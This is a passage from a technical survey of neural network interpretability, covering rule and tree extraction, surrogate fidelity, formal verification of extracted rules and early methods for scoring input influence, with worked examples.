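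Bastani and colleagues measured fidelity with the F₁ score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. For neural networks trained on three medical datasets, their trees scored 0.956, 0.997 and 0.842, while trees from the standard program CART scored 0.949, 0.964 and 0.820. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the extracted tree converges to the tree that the same procedure would build with unlimited queries. With enough queries, the procedure therefore gives repeatable results, but the tree may still disagree with the network because its number of nodes is fixed.

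### Trees that replace the network

Frosst and Hinton used a different kind of tree in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017). Each internal node of a soft decision tree computes a weighted sum of all the inputs and passes it through a sigmoid, which gives the probability of taking the right-hand branch. Each leaf holds a fixed probability for every class. Because the tree's output varies smoothly with its parameters, gradient descent can train the whole tree at once.

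They trained the tree on a blend of the true classes and the network's predicted probabilities. Training a simpler model on a more complex one's outputs is called distillation. The probabilities carry more information than the class alone, such as how much an image of a 3 looks like an 8. On handwritten digits, a tree trained only on the true classes reached 94.45% accuracy, a distilled tree 96.76%, and the network 99.21%. On a dataset of printed letters, distillation raised the tree's accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, but the networks it learned from reached 95.9%, so the distilled tree's predictions differed from theirs on at least 14.9% of the letters.

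That would be a serious fault if the tree were meant to explain the network, but Frosst and Hinton proposed using the tree instead of the network. The path through the tree is then the basis of the decision, so fidelity to the network no longer matters. However, the tree is less accurate than the network, and the path is hard to read because each of up to eight tests weighs every pixel in the image.

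Training all the nodes together can also make a tree unstable, a problem TREPAN avoids. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025), changes to the upper nodes of soft trees could drastically alter what the lower nodes did. Growing the tree step by step removed this instability and, for trees with enough nodes, brought performance closer to that of the original controller.

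### Learning Horn rules exactly

Another approach, the theory of learning from queries, aims to recover a hidden set of rules exactly. Much of it concerns Horn rules, such as "if A and B, then C", whose conditions and conclusion contain no "not". The classic algorithm needs two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether one input satisfies the hidden rules. An equivalence query tests whether a candidate rule set is equivalent to the hidden rules and, if not, returns a counterexample, which is an input on which the two differ.

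The algorithm starts with no rules and requests a counterexample. It uses membership queries to reduce the counterexample to the conditions that matter, adds the corresponding rules, and repeats until no counterexample remains. For m rules over n yes/no variables, it needs on the order of mn equivalence queries and m²n membership queries, according to *Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries* (2018). With 20 rules and 100 variables, that is roughly 2,000 equivalence queries and 40,000 membership queries, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs.

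A network can answer a membership query in a single run, but it can't answer an equivalence query. In *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks with Partial Interpretations*, Persia and Ozaki (2022) instead search random inputs for counterexamples. If a large enough sample contains none, the rules are probably right on most inputs drawn in the same way. But the theory required an unattainably large sample for their 204 variables, so they used a much smaller one and lost this guarantee.

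Persia and Ozaki turned the records of 165 liver-cancer patients into rules and trained a network to recognise whether a partly complete record was consistent with them. After 100 simulated equivalence queries, which took about 60 hours, the extracted rules disagreed with the network on 5.8% of test records. However, random records rarely break a rule, so accepting every record might also produce little disagreement, and the paper doesn't report that baseline. The rules had around 40 conditions each, far too many for most readers to follow.

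A network's decisions may not match any set of Horn rules. If two inputs satisfy a set of Horn rules, so does the input in which only their shared features are on. The four-input classifier breaks this pattern because it is positive when only a and b are on and when only a and c are on, but negative when only a is on. A learner can at best find the Horn envelope, which consists of all the Horn rules that hold for every positive case. Here these amount to "if d, then a", "if d, then b" and "if d, then c". Together they also admit four inputs that the network classifies as negative, so fidelity is 75%. *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Large Language Models* (2023) applies this kind of learning with a language model as the oracle.

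### Would a second run give the same tree?

Because the queries are random, two extractions from the same network can produce different trees. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from one model of diabetes risk (a random forest, which combines many decision trees) and compared them node by node. With 2,000 samples per node, an average of 52% of corresponding nodes were identical, compared with 22% for born-again trees. With 20,000 samples per node, the figures were 67% and 25%.

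*Approximation Trees* (2018) warns that many uses of trees in distillation may therefore reveal more about the particular sample than about the model. The trouble arises when two candidate tests are almost equally good. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, calculate how many queries are needed before a repeat would probably favour the same candidate:

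n > 2z²σ²/d²

Here d is the gap between the two candidates' average errors, and σ measures how much that gap varies from input to input. With 95% confidence and σ = 0.5, a gap of 0.05 requires about 540 queries, and a gap of 0.005 requires about 54,000. Zhou and colleagues limit the sample size for this reason, so some close comparisons stay unresolved.

A surrogate can be stable just because it is too simple to vary. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) makes this point about surrogates fitted around a single input, as in LIME. In its tests, ordinary decision trees were extremely stable, but on a diabetes dataset their fidelity score was only 0.562, compared with 0.920 for a more flexible kind of tree. Stability scores are therefore of little use without fidelity scores for the same surrogate.

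### How faithful are recent surrogates?

Small trees still imitate complicated networks imperfectly. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) distilled a network that controls a power grid into a tree with 100 leaves. The tree matched the network's first choice in 78.3% of test situations, and agreement rose to 99.9% on a looser measure that considers the top three choices. The stricter measure is the relevant one for an operator who wants to know why the network chose one action over a close alternative.

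A tree can also have high overall fidelity but match the network poorly in some leaves. In the earlier example with leaves A and B, the tree agrees with the network on 93% of all inputs but only 70% of those in leaf B. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for reasoning about decision trees, gives a separate fidelity estimate for each leaf, so the user can see how far to trust the rule that applies to a particular case.

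More queries can't help if the tree lacks the features needed to express the rule. *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification* (2026) studied networks that classify polynomials by their roots. For quadratics, a tree given the ratio b²/ac learned a threshold near 4, the value in the quadratic formula, but the method found no interpretable rule for fifth-degree polynomials.

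Larger surrogates can be much more faithful. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra examine 32 models that predict outcomes after a stroke. It could run the models on inputs of its choice but couldn't see inside them. It wrote formulas that add up many simple terms, rather than trees. These reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' scores on average, compared with 95.9% for a simpler formula designed by an analyst. The neural networks were the hardest to reproduce, at 94.1%.

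Liu and Yang also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two of the networks. The result was 95.1% with the weights and 94.7% without, so using queries alone lost almost nothing for networks of this size, though that may not hold in general. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) presents an algorithm that uses a network's internal representation to turn certain networks into trees faster than any known method that relies on queries alone. The formulas from GPT-6 Astra had a median of 128 terms, about ten times the dozen rules that Corbett-Clark thought a reader could accept.

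## Can a rule be proved true of a network?

A rule that agrees with a network on a million queries can still fail on the next input. For the four-input classifier, trying all sixteen possible inputs proves or disproves a rule, but a network with even one numerical input has infinitely many. Proving a rule for such a network requires reasoning about whole ranges of inputs at once. In 1995 Thrun, who had criticised unit-by-unit extraction, proposed validity interval analysis as a way to do this.

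### Proof by contradiction

The idea is to assume that some input breaks the rule and then show that no such input can exist. There are five steps:

1. Give every unit an interval that contains its possible outputs. The inputs in the rule's condition get the ranges stated there, and every other unit gets its full range, such as 0 to 1.
2. Add the opposite of the rule's conclusion. If the rule concludes "positive", restrict the output to values that mean "negative".
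3. Tighten the intervals forwards. The intervals in one layer limit the weighted sums in the next, which rules out some of the next layer's outputs.
4. Tighten them backwards. A unit's interval limits its weighted sum, and this limits the units that feed into it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until they produce a contradiction, which proves the rule, or until nothing changes.

The tightening uses linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. A sigmoid isn't linear, but it always rises, so each interval for a unit's output corresponds to one interval for its weighted sum. Every constraint within a single layer of weights is therefore linear.

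The rule "if a = 1, b = 1 and d = 0, then positive" can be proved true of the four-input classifier. Only c is free, so the score is 2 + 2 + 2c − 3, or 1 + 2c, which goes from 1 to 3 as c goes from 0 to 1. A negative class needs a score of 0 or less, which contradicts this range. Without the condition on d, the score could lie anywhere from −1 to 3. That range allows a negative case, and one occurs when a, b and d are 1 and c is 0.

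The backward step matters when the network has a hidden layer. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, one hidden unit outputs x, another outputs 1 − x, and the score is their sum minus 0.5. The score is always 0.5, so the class is always positive. The forward step gives each hidden unit the interval from 0 to 1 and the score the interval from −0.5 to 1.5, which doesn't rule out a negative class. The backward step starts from a score of 0 or less, which requires both hidden outputs to be at most 0.5. The first limit means x is at most 0.5, and the second means x is at least 0.5, so x must be exactly 0.5. A second forward step then gives a score of 0.5, which contradicts the assumption that it is 0 or less.

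An accepted rule is certain to be true because each step removes only values that can't occur in a counterexample. If nothing is left, there is no counterexample. The method can still miss true rules because it handles each layer of weights separately and records only the range of each unit, not which values occur together.

For example, let x and y lie between 0 and 1, and let three hidden units output x, y and 2 − x − y. Their sum is always 2. If the score is the sum minus 1.5, it is always 0.5 and the class is always positive. A negative class would need a sum of 1.5 or less. The analysis lowers the third unit's upper limit from 2 to 1.5 and then makes no further progress, because the intervals still allow outputs of 0, 0 and 1.5. No input produces those three values together, but the intervals can't represent that.

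### Rules for a robot arm

Validity interval analysis checks candidate rules, so something else has to supply them. Thrun started from a single input and widened the range of each feature in small steps as long as the analysis could still prove the rule. The search can also start with the rule "everything is positive" and split any rule the analysis can't prove into narrower ones. Thrun also suggested taking candidates from a decision tree and using the analysis to prove them.

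Thrun tested the first kind of search on a network that predicted the position of a robot arm from the angles of its five joints. Some joint angles would drive the arm into the table it stood on, and the rules had to separate these from the safe ones. The search for one rule started from the angles 30°, 80°, 20°, 60° and −20°, with an upper and a lower limit for each joint. It removed eight of these ten limits. The resulting rule was "if the second angle is at most 90.5° and the third is at most 27.3°, then safe", which covered 17.1% of the space of possible angles.

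Most rules covered far less:

| Rules | Average coverage per rule | Total coverage |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% |
| First 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% |
| First 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% |
| First 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% |

(Thrun also writes that 11 rules cover more than half of the space, which contradicts these figures.)

The last 9,000 rules added less than 23 percentage points. The boundary between safe and unsafe angles is curved, and each rule covers a box, so later rules fill ever smaller gaps beside the curve, and no finite number of boxes can fill them all. Thrun doubted that any technique could turn arbitrary networks into compact and accurate rules, and wrote that "Neural networks are their own best description". Filer and Austin's interval analysis also produced long rule sets, with 947 rules reaching 88% accuracy compared with the network's 96%.

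### Trading safety for brevity

Corbett-Clark treated this as a compromise the user should be able to choose. His method replaces each sigmoid with a chain of straight segments. This turns the class boundary, otherwise only implicit in the weights, into an explicit set of flat pieces. The method then fits rules to those pieces instead of to the training data.

Each rule consists of a prototype and a maximum city-block distance from it, which is the sum of the differences in each feature. Suppose the prototype is an applicant with an income of 20,000 and debts of 10,000, and the maximum distance is 8,000. An applicant with an income of 25,000 and debts of 12,000 is 5,000 + 2,000 = 7,000 away, so the rule applies. With two features, such a rule covers a diamond, whose slanted sides can follow a slanted boundary more closely than the sides of a box can.

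If every rule must stay on its own side of the boundary, the description is safe but may not cover some inputs near the boundary. Allowing rules to cross the boundary a little can increase coverage, but the rules then misclassify some inputs. Using fewer rules makes the explanation shorter but usually leaves more inputs uncovered. Corbett-Clark measured these properties separately, calling them comparative safety, effectiveness and parsimony, and repeated his extractions with the safety requirement relaxed. His final explanations used two rules for heart disease, two for diabetes, and either five or two for breast cancer.

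### How hard is it to check a rule?

A rule is false if some input meets its condition and gives the opposite of its conclusion. Checking for such an input is a case of the reachability problem, the problem of deciding whether any input within given limits leads a network to an output within given limits. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flawed proofs that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. If such an input exists, there is a short certificate of this that can be checked quickly, but no known algorithm finds one efficiently in every case.

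Here the certificate is a list of which ReLU units are on. Once the list is fixed, the network is linear, so linear programming can solve the rest of the problem. But the number of possible lists doubles with each added unit. Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

The proof that Zhou cites for the hardness of rule extraction, by Golea in 1996, was about finding rules. Reachability shows that checking a rule someone has already found can be hard too. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, by Adrian Wurm, separates three problems:

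- **Truth:** given a network and a rule, does the conclusion hold for every input that meets the condition?
- **Consistency:** given only a set of rules, could any network obey all of them?
- **Exhaustiveness:** given only a set of rules, do they allow at most one output for each input?

The rules "if x ≤ 0, the output is 0" and "if x is between −1 and 1, the output is 1" fail the last two tests. They contradict each other at x = 0, and they allow any output at x = 2.

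Wurm proved that the first problem is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, whether the rules test single features, weighted sums or M of N conditions. This means that a single counterexample quickly shows that a rule is false, but there is no known way to give a short proof of every true rule. The other two problems are at least as hard for the same kinds of rule. Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, although Thrun had verified them thirty years before.

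Wurm also proved that if a finite set of such rules is both consistent and exhaustive for a ReLU network, the network's output must be constant. Wherever the output varies, there is a small region in which no rule starts or stops applying. A second network could rearrange the outputs within that region and still satisfy every rule. This result concerns exact numerical outputs, so rules may still fully determine which class a network assigns. For example, the class assigned by a single-unit network depends only on whether one weighted sum exceeds a threshold, and two rules can state that.

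Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared types of model by how hard it is to answer questions about their individual decisions. They considered yes/no inputs and four questions, which are easy to answer for the case a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, d = 0:

- Can changing at most k features change the class? Here one change is enough, since turning a off lowers the score to −1.
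- Does a given set of the case's feature values guarantee the class? The values of a, b and d do.
- Is there a set of at most k values that guarantees the class? There is for k = 3, but not for k = 2.
- If only some features are known, how many ways of filling in the rest give the positive class? If only a = 1 and b = 1 are known, three of the four ways do.

The answers get much harder to find for larger models, but not equally so for every type:

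| Question | Decision diagram | Single unit | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the class | Efficient | Efficient | NP-complete |
| Checking a set of values | Efficient | Efficient | co-NP-complete |
| Finding a small enough set | NP-complete | Efficient | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting | Efficient | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The decision diagrams generalise decision trees by allowing branches to merge. #P is the counting version of NP, and Σ₂ᵖ is a class of problems that researchers believe to be harder than NP. The third question is in Σ₂ᵖ for ReLU networks because it combines a search over sets of values with a search, for each set, over all the inputs that share those values.

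For a single unit, the third question can be answered by sorting the features by how much changing each one would lower the score. In the example, the score is 1, so the class stays positive only if the features left out can lower it by less than 1 in total. Changing a, b or d would lower it by 2, while changing c would raise it. Only c can be left out, so the smallest set has three values. This method doesn't work for networks with hidden units, because the effect of changing one feature can depend on the others.

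These are worst-case results, and many particular networks are easier. But some extraction problems look intractable without simplification. *Extraction of Fuzzy Logic Rules from Data* (Holena, 2005) describes an algorithm that could in principle extract fuzzy rules from ordinary multilayer perceptrons, but it involves doubly exponential computations. A computation that takes 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps needs more than four billion of them when n is 5.

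### Modern verifiers

Neural network verifiers are programs that try to prove a property of a network for every input in a given range. Researchers have compared them in an annual competition since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 25 sets of tasks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13 tools, with α,β-CROWN first.

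α,β-CROWN improves on plain intervals in two ways. It bounds units with linear formulas, which keep track of how the units depend on the same inputs. In the example that defeated validity interval analysis, the three hidden outputs are x, y and 2 − x − y. When a verifier adds these formulas, x and y cancel, leaving a score of exactly 0.5. This proves the rule at once.

When the bounds are too loose, α,β-CROWN uses branch and bound. It takes a ReLU unit that could be either on or off, treats the two possibilities as separate cases, and computes tighter bounds for each. It keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. With unlimited time, this search would prove every true rule, but the number of cases can grow exponentially, so verifiers stop at a time limit.

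Some of the competition's tasks have the same form as Thrun's rules. For example, Collins Aerospace supplied networks that predict the remaining life of an aircraft component, with properties such as "if the inputs lie in these ranges, the prediction lies in that range". Another set of tasks uses 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 units, that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each.

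The largest network that Ladner and colleagues describe is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its tasks range from changing one pixel to changing all of them, so a network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard a task is. Even the best tools can fail on smaller networks. On six image classifiers trained to be provably robust to small changes, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 tasks within 1,000 seconds each. For one of these networks, it failed to settle 14.3% of the tasks.

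A proof also depends on the verifier being correct. The competition includes tasks with known answers to expose bugs, and it deducts 150 points for a wrong answer but awards only 10 for a right one. Many verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their calculations. The class of an input extremely close to the class boundary can therefore depend on the software that runs the network.

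### Finding a sufficient reason

A verifier can also explain a single decision by finding a sufficient reason, sometimes called an abductive explanation. This is a minimal set of the input's feature values that guarantees the network's class whatever values the other features take. "Minimal" means that the guarantee fails if any value in the set is left out.

The deletion algorithm finds a sufficient reason by calling a verifier once per feature:

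1. Fix every feature at its value in the input.
2. Free one feature, so that it can take any value, together with any features freed earlier.
3. Ask the verifier whether the class can change. If it can't, leave the feature free. If it can, fix the feature again.
4. Do the same for each remaining feature.

For a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, d = 0, freeing a allows a score of −1, so a stays fixed, and the same is true of b. Freeing c gives scores from 1 to 3, so c stays free. Freeing d as well allows a score of −1 again, so d stays fixed. The sufficient reason is a = 1, b = 1 and d = 0, the rule that the interval calculation proved earlier. One pass is enough, because a feature that can't be freed at one step can't be freed later, when more of the others are free. Thrun's search for robot-arm rules also began with one input and removed limits as long as a proof still held.

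The result can depend on the order in which the algorithm tries to free the features. Suppose a network classifies an input as positive if x is on or if y and z are both on, and in the input being explained all three are on. If the algorithm tries x first, it frees x and must then keep y and z. If it tries y first, it frees y and z and keeps only x. Both explanations are minimal, but only the second is minimum, meaning the smallest possible.

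Finding the smallest one is the Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem from the table. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) studied networks that add up separate functions of the features. If each function uses only one feature, the number of verifier calls grows linearly with the number of features. They proved that the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard again once functions can combine several features, even if the number of features per function has a fixed limit. They also found manageable special cases, such as networks in which few of these combinations overlap.

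### How large can the network be?

For images, researchers usually accept a weaker guarantee, which lets the pixels outside the explanation vary only within a small distance ε of their original values. The explanation therefore holds for images close to the original and may fail for others.

In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban applied this approach to networks with up to 230,000 ReLU units and 17.2 million parameters. At that size, many verifier calls reach the time limit without an answer. When that happens, the deletion algorithm has to keep the feature, so its explanation is still sufficient but may not be minimal. On three images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the algorithm took about seven hours per image and kept 731 features on average. It found no counterexamples, so it did not show that any of those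 features was necessary.

The alternative from De Palma and colleagues puts undecided features in a separate group and lets them vary during later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On the same three images, it took under two hours per image and kept 733 features, with counterexamples for 467 of them. But these counterexamples are weaker evidence that a feature matters, because the undecided features may have caused the change of class. In a small example with nine features, the eighth was irrelevant under the standard method but had a counterexample under the new one.

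Another way to save time is to free many features at once. Checking each feature separately can't justify this. If a class is positive whenever x or y is on, and both are on, either can be freed alone but not both together. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) instead uses linear bounds to add up the worst effect of a whole group of features. On a CIFAR-10 network with five convolutional layers, for which exact methods ran out of time or memory, this freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels in about 32 minutes. Some of the 548 pixels left in the explanation may be unnecessary, because the bounds are too loose to free every irrelevant pixel.

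Boumazouza and colleagues combined their method with an exact verifier on a much smaller network that recognises handwritten digits. The explanations contained an average of 114 of the 784 pixels and took 34 seconds each to compute.

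## How did early methods score the influence of each input?

A sufficient reason either includes a feature or leaves it out. If a network relies heavily on blood pressure and slightly on age, the reason may list both without showing which matters more. Influence scores give each input a number instead. Researchers in the 1980s and 1990s computed these scores from changes in the output, from derivatives, from weights, or from the activations of hidden units (their outputs for a particular case). These quantities can rank the same inputs differently, even in a network with two inputs and two hidden units.

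### Changing one input at a time

Alongside their 1988 rule search, Saito and Nakano scored the symptoms in their headache-diagnosis network. Corbett-Clark describes two versions of these scores, which they called relation factors. One switches a single symptom on while all the others are off. The other changes the symptom in every case in the data and averages the effect. If f is the network's output, the scores for symptom i are:

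isolated effect = f(only i on) − f(all symptoms off)

average effect = mean over all cases of [f(case with i on) − f(case with i off)]

An input's isolated effect can differ a lot from its average effect. In the four-input classifier, a has a weight of 2 and d has a weight of −2. With all inputs off, the score is −3 and the logistic output is 0.05. Switching a on raises the output to 0.27, and switching d on lowers it to 0.01. By isolated effect, a is more than five times as influential as d, but only because the output was already near zero and couldn't fall much further. Averaged over all sixteen input combinations, the effects are 0.29 and −0.29.

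Saito and Nakano showed that their relation factors agreed with the ones doctors used. That suggests the network had learned medically sensible relationships, but one number per symptom can't show how symptoms combine. For example, switching a on raises the output by 0.29 on average, but the actual increase is 0.46 in three of the eight settings of b, c and d, 0.22 in four and 0.04 in one.

William Baxt, a physician, changed one input at a time in the training cases of a network that diagnosed heart attacks, and drew a histogram of the changes in output. For some inputs, the histogram had two separate peaks. In *A Neural Network Trained to Identify the Presence of Myocardial Infarction*, Baxt (1994) attributed the peaks to the same finding having a markedly different effect depending on the patient's other findings. The average change would have fallen between the peaks and described neither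 group of patients.

Some of these relationships conflicted with accepted clinical teaching. Baxt argued that they must still add to the network's performance because it was so accurate, but a network can be accurate overall and still use some relationships that don't help. *Bootstrapping Confidence Intervals for Clinical Input Variable Effects* (Baxt and White, 1995) addressed a different doubt, how precisely the data determine each effect, by repeating the calculation on many resampled versions of the data (bootstrapping).

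Ecologists adopted two similar methods for numerical inputs, which de Oña and Garrido (2014), in *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models*, describe in detail. The perturb method adds noise to one input and measures the mean squared difference between the old and new outputs. De Oña and Garrido set the noise at 10% to 50% of the input's value, so an input of zero never moves. The profile method has four steps:

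1. Divide the input's range into ten equal intervals, which gives 11 values.
2. Hold all other inputs at their minimum, then at their lower quartile, median, upper quartile and maximum, and record the output at each of the 11 values every time.
3. Take the median of the five outputs at each value, which gives a curve.
4. Score the input by the difference between the curve's highest and lowest points.

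Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020), in *NeuralSens*, point out that the profile method may analyse combinations of input values that the data don't contain, a problem it shares with TREPAN's queries. A partial dependence plot instead keeps the other inputs at their values in each real case and averages the outputs. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, score each input by the standard deviation of its curve in this plot. An input with a flat curve scores zero, even if the curve is flat only because opposite effects cancel. Greenwell and colleagues warn that these plots can mislead when inputs interact strongly.

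### Taking derivatives

All of these scores depend on how far the input moves. Making the change ever smaller removes that choice and leads to the partial derivative. Engelbrecht (1999), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Multilayer Neural Networks*, starts from the Taylor expansion, which for an output f and a change Δ in an input x is

f(x + Δ) = f(x) + Δf′(x) + ½Δ²f″(x) + …

When Δ is small enough, the later terms hardly matter, and the first derivative gives the effect of the change. For a network with one hidden layer of logistic units and a logistic output y, the derivative with respect to input i is

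∂y/∂xᵢ = y(1 − y) × Σⱼ vⱼhⱼ(1 − hⱼ)wᵢⱼ

Here hⱼ is the output of hidden unit j, wᵢⱼ is the weight from input i to that unit, and vⱼ is the weight from that unit to the output. The sum covers every path from the input to the output. The factors y(1 − y) and hⱼ(1 − hⱼ) are the slopes of the sigmoids. Each slope is 0.25 when its unit's output is 0.5 and almost zero when that output is near 0 or 1, so an input has little influence through a unit near either extreme.

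The four-input classifier has no hidden layer, so each derivative is y(1 − y) times the input's weight. For a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, d = 0, y is 0.73, and the derivatives are 0.39 for a, b and c and −0.39 for d. These inputs are either on or off, so they never change by a small amount. Going by the derivatives, turning a off would lower the output by 0.39 and turning c on would raise it by 0.39, but the actual changes are a drop of 0.46 and a rise of 0.22.

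In this case, c also gets the same score as a, even though the class is positive whatever the value of c. The derivative measures how the output would respond to a small change in the current inputs, not how much each feature contributed to the current class.

Jacek Zurada and colleagues used derivatives in 1994 to find inputs that a network did not need. Engelbrecht applied the same idea to hidden units and individual weights. He also used derivatives to locate class boundaries, where the output changes quickly, and then trained networks only on the cases nearest those boundaries. Goh and Wong's point sensitivity index is similar but does not use calculus. To compute it, they added a small amount δ to an input, summed the absolute changes in output over all cases, and plotted the total against the input's value. They then loosely derived rules from the peaks.

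Engelbrecht tested whether a network's derivatives match those of the function it has learned. He trained networks on known functions of one variable, such as sin(2π(1 − z²)), and found that the networks' derivatives were accurate. These were favourable conditions, because with only one input, its effect can't be confused with that of another.

Computing a single score per input also requires combining the derivatives from many cases. Positive and negative derivatives cancel in an average. Squaring them first prevents this but discards the direction of the effect. As a compromise, Rasmussen, Schmah and colleagues, in *Visualization of Nonlinear Classification Models in Neuroimaging*, group brain scans with similar inputs and similar derivatives, then average the signed derivatives within each group.

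Derivatives also depend on the units of each input. The derivative for income is 1,000 times larger if income is measured in thousands of pounds instead of pounds. Pizarroso and colleagues therefore recommend putting all inputs on a common scale first.

### Multiplying the weights

Scores based on weights need no data at all. In 1991 Garson proposed following each input's connections through the hidden layer and adding up their sizes. In 2002 Olden and Jackson described a similar score that keeps the signs, now known as connection weights or Olden's method. *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks* (2021) gives both formulas, here in the notation used above:

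Garson's score for input i = Σⱼ ( |wᵢⱼvⱼ| / Σₖ |wₖⱼvⱼ| )

connection weights for input i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ

The sum over k covers all the inputs, so Garson's score assigns each input a share of every hidden unit, then adds each input's shares across the hidden units. Dividing by the total over all inputs expresses the result as a percentage.

Suppose a network has inputs x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units with output weights of 1:

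| | Weight to hidden unit 1 | Weight to hidden unit 2 | Garson | Connection weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | −3 | 75% | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 | 25% | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Garson's score rates x₁ as three times as important as x₂, while the connection weights method gives x₁ no influence. Neither formula includes the biases, even though which result is closer to the truth depends on them.

Let the output be the sum of the two hidden units' logistic outputs. If both biases are 0 and x₂ is 0, the hidden units receive 3x₁ and −3x₁. The logistic function maps opposite numbers to values that add up to 1, so the output is 1 whatever x₁ is. Garson's 75% is then badly misleading. (If x₂ is 1, x₁ does have some effect. Moving it from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 1.46 to 1.10.)

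If both biases are −2 and x₂ is still 0, the output is 0.24 when x₁ is 0 and 0.74 when x₁ is 1 or −1. Moving x₂ from 0 to 1, with x₁ at 0, raises the output only to 0.54. Here x₁ matters more, but its connection-weight score is still zero because the formula adds an upward and a downward effect, which cancel in the sum but not in the network. A medical input could easily behave like this if both high and low values are dangerous.

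Derivatives can miss this effect too. The derivative is 0 at x₁ = 0, the bottom of the U-shaped curve, and it is 0.57 at x₁ = 1 and −0.57 at x₁ = −1. The signed average is therefore also 0, and only averaging the squared or absolute derivatives reveals the effect.

Without the slopes of the sigmoids, the derivative formula becomes the connection-weight formula, so the two scores rank inputs identically if all the hidden units have the same slope. If the units are linear, the slopes are constant, and *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* notes that contributions can then be inferred directly from the model's linear coefficients. Connection weights become less informative as the slopes vary more between units and cases.

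Papers use different formulas under the name "Garson's method". In the version above, |vⱼ| appears in both the numerator and the denominator for each hidden unit, so it cancels. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* simplifies the formula this way, leaving only the weights into the hidden layer. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* instead multiplies each share by |vⱼ|, which gives more weight to hidden units that matter more to the output.

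For example, let x₁ and x₂ have weights of 3 and 1 into a hidden unit with an output weight of 10, and 1 and 3 into another with an output weight of 0.1. Each input scores 50% if the output weights cancel out of the formula, but x₁ scores about 75% if they don't. The second result makes more sense because the second hidden unit barely affects the output. *Modeling the relationship between residents’ happiness and human settlement quality*, a recent application, gives another formula, with squared weights. Garson percentages from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

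Neither method shows whether a score is larger than chance would produce. *Methodological Issues in Building, Training, and Testing Artificial Neural Networks* describes Olden and Jackson's randomization test, which does. The test shuffles the outcomes to break any real relationship with the inputs, trains a new network on the shuffled data, and records the products of its weights. Repeating this many times shows how large the products can be by chance. The user can then prune connections in the original network whose products are not clearly larger than those from the shuffled data.

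### Including the activations

A large weight has no effect on a case if the unit behind it is off. In 1989 Sanger's contribution analysis combined the two. According to Corbett-Clark, it scores hidden unit j for output k and case p as

contribution = vⱼₖ × hⱼ(p)

where vⱼₖ is the weight from the hidden unit to the output and hⱼ(p) is the unit's activation for that case. A unit with a weight of 5 and an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.5. One with a weight of 2 and an activation of 0.9 contributes 1.8, and one with a weight of 0.1 and an activation of 1 contributes 0.1. The weights alone would put the 5 on top, and the activations alone would put the last unit on top, but the second unit contributes the most.

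Sanger applied this to NETtalk, a network that learned to convert English text into speech. Sejnowski and Rosenberg, who built it, had found that about 20% of its 80 hidden units were highly active for any given input. They learned little from plotting the activations, but grouping letter-to-sound pairs by their average activations completely separated vowels from consonants. Sanger's analysis produced a number for every combination of hidden unit, output and case. He summarised this large table with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. His conclusions were general, for example that each hidden unit has less responsibility when the network has more of them.

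Contribution analysis explains the output by scoring hidden units, which may have no clear meaning. The same product could score the inputs of a network without a hidden layer. In the usual case for the four-input classifier, a and b would each contribute 2, while c and d would contribute 0 because they are off. These contributions and the bias add up to the score of 1. But d's contribution is 0 even though the class depends on d being off.

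### The 1995 saliency map

Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995), in *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps*, measured influence on the network's error instead of its output. They defined the saliency of an input as the rise in training error after removing that input and retraining:

saliency of i = E(retrained without i) − E(with all inputs)

Their inputs came from positron emission tomography (PET), which indirectly measures activity throughout the brain. Eight people had eight scans each, 64 in all, while moving their eyes at different rates. A network learned to predict the rate from the scan. The researchers masked out the irrelevant part of each image, which left 34,863 voxels (three-dimensional pixels). Computing every saliency exactly would have required retraining the network 34,863 times.

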